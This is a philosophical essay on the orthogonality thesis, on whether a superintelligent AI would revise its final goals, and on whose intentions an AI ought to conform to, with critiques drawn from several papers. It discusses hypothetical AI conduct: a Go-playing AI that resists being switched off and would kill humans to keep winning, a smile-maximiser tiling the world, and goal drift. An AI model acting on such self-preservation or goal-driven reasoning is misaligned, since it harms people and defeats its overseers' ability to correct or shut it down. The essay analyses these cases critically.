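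The oracle case is Armstrong's best, but a human-level AI might not know what to ask the oracle, so the pair could fall well short of a single mind with the same knowledge. One reader suggested that an agent may be able to improve itself past some threshold only if it has philosophical ability, meaning the ability to make progress on confused problems that nobody can yet state formally. This ability may also lead any agent that has it to one particular goal. The reader thought Armstrong had no grounds for calling this very unlikely. Armstrong replied that philosophers have made progress on how to decide well given a goal, but none on how to have better goals, which many moral philosophers would dispute. Neither of them could show how likely the link between philosophical ability and a particular goal is. But the reader's proposal requires the link to hold for every agent past the threshold,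 and it does not explain why the shared goal would be to do what one's designer wanted.

### Two notions of intelligence

Müller and Cannon object to how others use the thesis that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. As they reconstruct it, the standard argument for existential risk from AI combines this thesis with the premise that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control. They accept both claims but think "intelligence" means something different in each. The premise about superintelligence concerns *general* intelligence, the human kind and more of it. The thesis is true only of *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. Human beings can also ask whether an end is worth pursuing. An adult playing chess with a small child may decide to lose, or leave the game because something more important has come up. If a superintelligence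 has general intelligence, it should be able to question its ends in the same way.

Müller and Cannon illustrate the difficulty with an imaginary descendant of AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go. Stories in which it threatens humanity require it to have thoughts such as "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" and "I should kill all humans because that would improve my chances of winning", but never thoughts such as "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". A system that can reason about its electricity supply is already thinking beyond its original problem. Müller and Cannon see no reason for its thinking to stop just short of ethics, and call that limit arbitrary.

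However, a system can have a thought without that thought changing its plans. A superintelligent Go player would surely understand that people rate some things above Go, but this would change nothing unless something in the system responds to it. The thought of being turned off does change its plans, because being turned off affects how often it wins. The smile-counter can likewise reflect on its final goal as long as it likes. It did so when it considered rewriting itself, and it judged the alternatives by the number of smiles.

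Müller and Cannon would say that this assumes there is no better standard to judge by. They see it as a kind of relativism that people who warn of existential risk rarely state and hardly ever defend. That is a good complaint against anyone who claims that a superintelligence *could not* revise its goals. But their evidence for revision is that humans sometimes reflect on their goals, change them and act accordingly, which shows only that intelligence and revision can go together. To rule out the smile-counter, they would have to show that every general intelligence that reflects on a bad goal gives it up. Armstrong's paper begins with a list of eminent scientists that includes Philipp Lenard, a Nobel laureate who was certainly capable of reflection and became a committed Nazi. One machine like that would be enough for the warnings about AI to be right. Müller and Cannon accept that a merely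 instrumental AI could do very great damage, though they do not expect that damage to come from superintelligence.

In *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, Wright and Sparks (2023) hold that a machine which takes sophisticated means to pointless ends "isn't really an intelligent machine". They may be right about what "intelligent" ought to mean. But Armstrong guards against this objection by offering to say "efficient" instead, and an efficient smile-counter would cover the world just as thoroughly. Wright and Sparks's proposal makes most sense as advice to designers, who could try to build machines that respond to reasons for and against their ends.

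### Could an autonomous agent revise its final goal?

In robotics, an autonomous machine works without human guidance, but in philosophy since Kant, an autonomous agent gives itself its law, which includes deciding what to aim at. In *Fully Autonomous AI*, Totschnig (2020) argues that a machine could be autonomous in Kant's sense. He disputes the reasoning that kept the smile-counter from rewriting its goal.

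He makes two points about how an agent's goal depends on its view of the world. The first is about what the goal means. Suppose a machine that maximises paperclips has used up all the paper and all the people who might have clipped it. Whether a bent wire that can never hold paper is still a paperclip depends on what fixes the meaning of a word, and no one can predict what a superintelligence would conclude about that. Technical terms don't solve the problem permanently, because they rest on theories that may turn out to be false. Someone ordered today to collect phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought escaped from burning things, would not know how to begin.

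This is a problem for agents whose goal is a description they have to interpret, and it resembles that of the machine unsure what its designers meant by "happy". It applies less to an agent whose goal is code that returns a score, though even that agent might have trouble if it came to think of the world in terms that its code did not fit. But a shift in meaning can go in any direction, and Totschnig himself concludes that designers cannot foresee where it will end.

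His other point, which he considers beyond dispute, is about validity. A general intelligence would understand that a goal has force only if some higher value supports it, and is otherwise "irrelevant and moot". So it would not pursue just any goal that people gave it, but would look for values and adopt a goal that matches them.

"Goal" can mean something an agent has reason to pursue or something it is in fact set up to pursue. Totschnig's claim is plausible for goals in the first sense, but a thirsty man still wants water if he becomes convinced that nothing has value, and a machine could likewise conclude that its goal has no justification and still pursue it. Totschnig expects a general AI to change its original goal whichever of four theories about the source of value is true. One of these is subjectivism, which holds that values come from the agent's own will. Yet subjectivism does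 not seem to require an agent to change a goal, such as producing smiles, that it finds in its own will.

In *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, Dennis (2020) replies to Totschnig as a computer scientist. She agrees that AIs are likely to change their goals, but for more practical reasons. The argument that they never will assumes a perfect reasoner. A real machine predicts imperfectly, so it may choose an action without foreseeing that the action will change its goal. It may also settle for a good enough option when the best takes too long to compute, or prefer a safe option to a risky one that is better on average. In either case, the proof that it will protect its goal no longer holds.

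Such changes should give designers little reassurance. If each redesign has a 1% chance of accidentally altering the goal, the chance of at least one alteration in 100 redesigns is about 63%, and nothing in the process steers the result towards what the designers wanted.

Dennis, however, doubts that an agent must be able to change its ultimate goal to count as fully autonomous. A machine that always aims to serve humanity might make paperclips while people are short of them, then turn to something else. Most people would call it autonomous, although its goal of serving humanity never changes. In all of Totschnig's examples, the AI discovers its values for itself. If people could instead state their own values accurately and give them to the AI, it might be both autonomous and friendly. It would again be friendly because somebody had designed it that way.

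Bostrom and Yudkowsky warn against imagining AI as human, and Totschnig objects that they imagine it as today's software. Segerdahl (2022), an ethicist at Uppsala who discussed the paper, suspects that the debate is a search for the right human self-image to project on future machines, and asks whether that search makes sense. That doubt is reasonable for forecasts, but the claim that reason binds every agent is supposed to hold whatever machines turn out to be like.

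### Does agency bring aims of its own?

The most developed attempt to defend that claim is *constitutivism*, which Enoch (2011), in *Shmagency revisited*, describes as a family of attempts to ground norms in the standards, motives or aims that make something an action or an agent. For example, somebody who pushes chess pieces around with no regard for checkmate isn't really playing chess. If action has an aim in the same way, everyone who acts has that aim and can be criticized for falling short of it. This would explain how a norm could bind an agent that has no particular desire to comply.

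The philosophers Christine Korsgaard and David Velleman made the view influential. Korsgaard holds that to act is to make oneself into a unified agent that determines its own actions instead of merely having impulses. She argues that an agent can do this only by acting on principles it could will as laws for everyone, which brings her close to Kant's morality. On Velleman's more modest account, an agent tries to do what makes sense to it given how it understands itself.

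Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, challenges constitutivism by imagining a *shmagent*, which is very like an agent but lacks whatever aim the constitutivist says agents must have. Told that its movements don't count as actions unless it aims at constituting itself, the shmagent replies that it is content to perform "shmactions" and asks why it should be an agent. Enoch argues that if it has no reason to be one, the rules of agency have no more authority over it than the rules of chess have over someone with no reason to play. If it does have a reason, that reason came from somewhere other than agency, and constitutivism has not explained where norms come from.

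Constitutivists often reply that no one can opt out of agency. Asking for reasons is already an action, so the shmagent takes part in agency by objecting to it. Critics answer that being unable to leave a game doesn't show that one ought to try to win it. A prisoner forced to play chess every day may still have no reason to care about checkmate. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) argues that philosophers have considerably overestimated the objection, because both sides have misunderstood where the authority of agency's norm comes from. *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* accepts that there may be no reason to be an agent, but argues that the nature of agency could still give reasons to those who are agents. Parenthood may work this way, since a father has reason to feed his baby even if he had no good reason to become a father.

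That last reply seems right, but it helps only with beings that are agents in the constitutivist's sense. The smile-counter is an agent only in the thin sense used in this debate. The aims that come with that kind of agency are also thin, roughly to have coherent preferences and to choose means that suit one's ends, and the smile-counter already meets them. If agency requires more, such as willing universal laws, then the smile-counter may be a shmagent, which would go on tiling without needing to argue the point with anyone.

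This isn't a problem for constitutivists, because their theory is about what agents have reason to do, and people often ignore their reasons. But neither Korsgaard nor Velleman includes a designer in the aim they attribute to agents. The smile-counter does rather well by Velleman's standard, since it knows that it ranks outcomes by smiles and its conduct therefore makes perfect sense to it. Korsgaard's standard would require it to respect all rational beings, but its makers would have no greater claim on it than anyone else.

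### The killer robot

Even if an argument of this kind succeeded and reason led every sufficiently intelligent agent to morality, it would not follow that every such agent must do what its designer intended. The 2014 open thread describes a killer robot that a flipped sign made peaceful. If every rational agent must do what its designer intended, this robot ought to correct the sign and destroy the village, even though that would be immoral.

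| Designer's wish | What the code favours | The conformity goal requires | Morality requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect the village | Protecting it | Protecting it | Protecting it |
| Protect the village | Destroying it (sign error) | Protecting it | Protecting it |
| Destroy the village | Destroying it | Destroying it | Sparing it |
| Destroy the village | Sparing it (sign error) | Destroying it | Sparing it |

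The conformity goal and morality agree in the rows where the designer means well and conflict in the others. They are easy to confuse in the second row, which resembles the cases Hibbard and Loosemore had in mind, where decent people make a mistake in the code. One of Loosemore's defenders accepted that the two can conflict, saying that an AI designed to kill humanity would do so and would not turn pacifist because of an ambiguity in its goal. That position is consistent, but it means that the conformity goal's authority can't rest on ethics.

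A defender could retreat to the claim that reason requires an agent to serve its designer's *good* intentions. But then the agent's reason comes from the goodness of the intentions, and it would have the same reason to serve a stranger's good intentions. Wright and Sparks draw a similar consequence for Russell's machines. Because what people want is sometimes not an especially good thing to do, Wright and Sparks would like machines to judge for themselves which ends are good. Designers may find this alarming even if they are good people, because moral reflection could lead to conclusions they do not expect. Müller and Cannon remark that there are some arguments that human extinction is ethically the best solution, and that a superintelligent being might come to accept this, perhaps without harming anyone.

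Armstrong points out that malicious designers who suspected that intelligent machines were drifting towards morality would do everything they could to stop it. All superintelligences would converge on morality only if every such attempt failed, including attempts by people who knew exactly what they were trying to prevent.

*Against Coercion* (2026) relies less on reason alone. It considers an AI that can delete its built-in moral disposition, which the paper calls taking the "Psychopathy Pill". It argues that the AI could freely decline the pill, provided that its makers let it exercise its capacities as an agent and that others accept it as one. This is quite plausible, since an agent that cares about others will judge the pill partly by what it would do to them afterwards. But the same reasoning gives an agent that never had the disposition no reason to want it, so people still have to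 supply it.

### Whose intention counts?

Real systems come from large organisations, not from the single designer with one wish assumed so far, and Fourie notes that people impose different ends on these systems at different levels. The training goal, the deployment goal, the institution's purpose and the user's immediate wishes may all differ. Even an agent with a perfect conformity goal would have to know which of these to conform to.

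It cannot always follow the majority. Say three designers agree that their machine should make people happy, but rank the ways of doing it differently:

| | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Hospitals | Schools | Parks |
| Ben | Schools | Parks | Hospitals |
| Chloe | Parks | Hospitals | Schools |

Two of the three designers prefer hospitals to schools, two prefer schools to parks, and two prefer parks to hospitals. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet discovered that majority preferences can be circular in this way. An agent that ranked plans by what most of its designers intended would have circular preferences, a fault the smile-counter doesn't have. The designers can avoid the circularity by letting Ana decide, or by scoring the options and adding up the scores. But somebody has to pick the method, and the designers may disagree about that too.

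A single designer can also want something other than what the design specifies. Suppose a company publishes a rule that its assistant will never help an employer read staff members' private messages. The head of the company approved the rule for appearances and privately hopes the assistant will make an exception for her. Both the rule and her hope could plausibly count as the designer's intention. The staff relied on the rule, which seems an excellent reason to follow it, but this reason comes from what the company owes them, not from what its head wanted.

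Intentions also go out of date. Totschnig asks whether someone who receives an order in obsolete terms should read it as its writers understood it at the time, or as they would have understood it had they known what we know now. On the first reading, the phlogiston collector should report that the job is impossible, while on the second he has to work out what eighteenth-century chemists would have wanted instead. Lawyers have long argued over the same choice when interpreting old constitutions, and they have the advantage of working with texts that many people debated line by line.

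Designers often have no intention that covers the case an agent faces. Those who told their machine to make people happy may never have considered whether someone who is contentedly sedated all day would count. If the agent asks them, they will answer, and may well give more than one answer. But they will be making up their minds as they answer, and what they say may depend on how the agent phrases the question.
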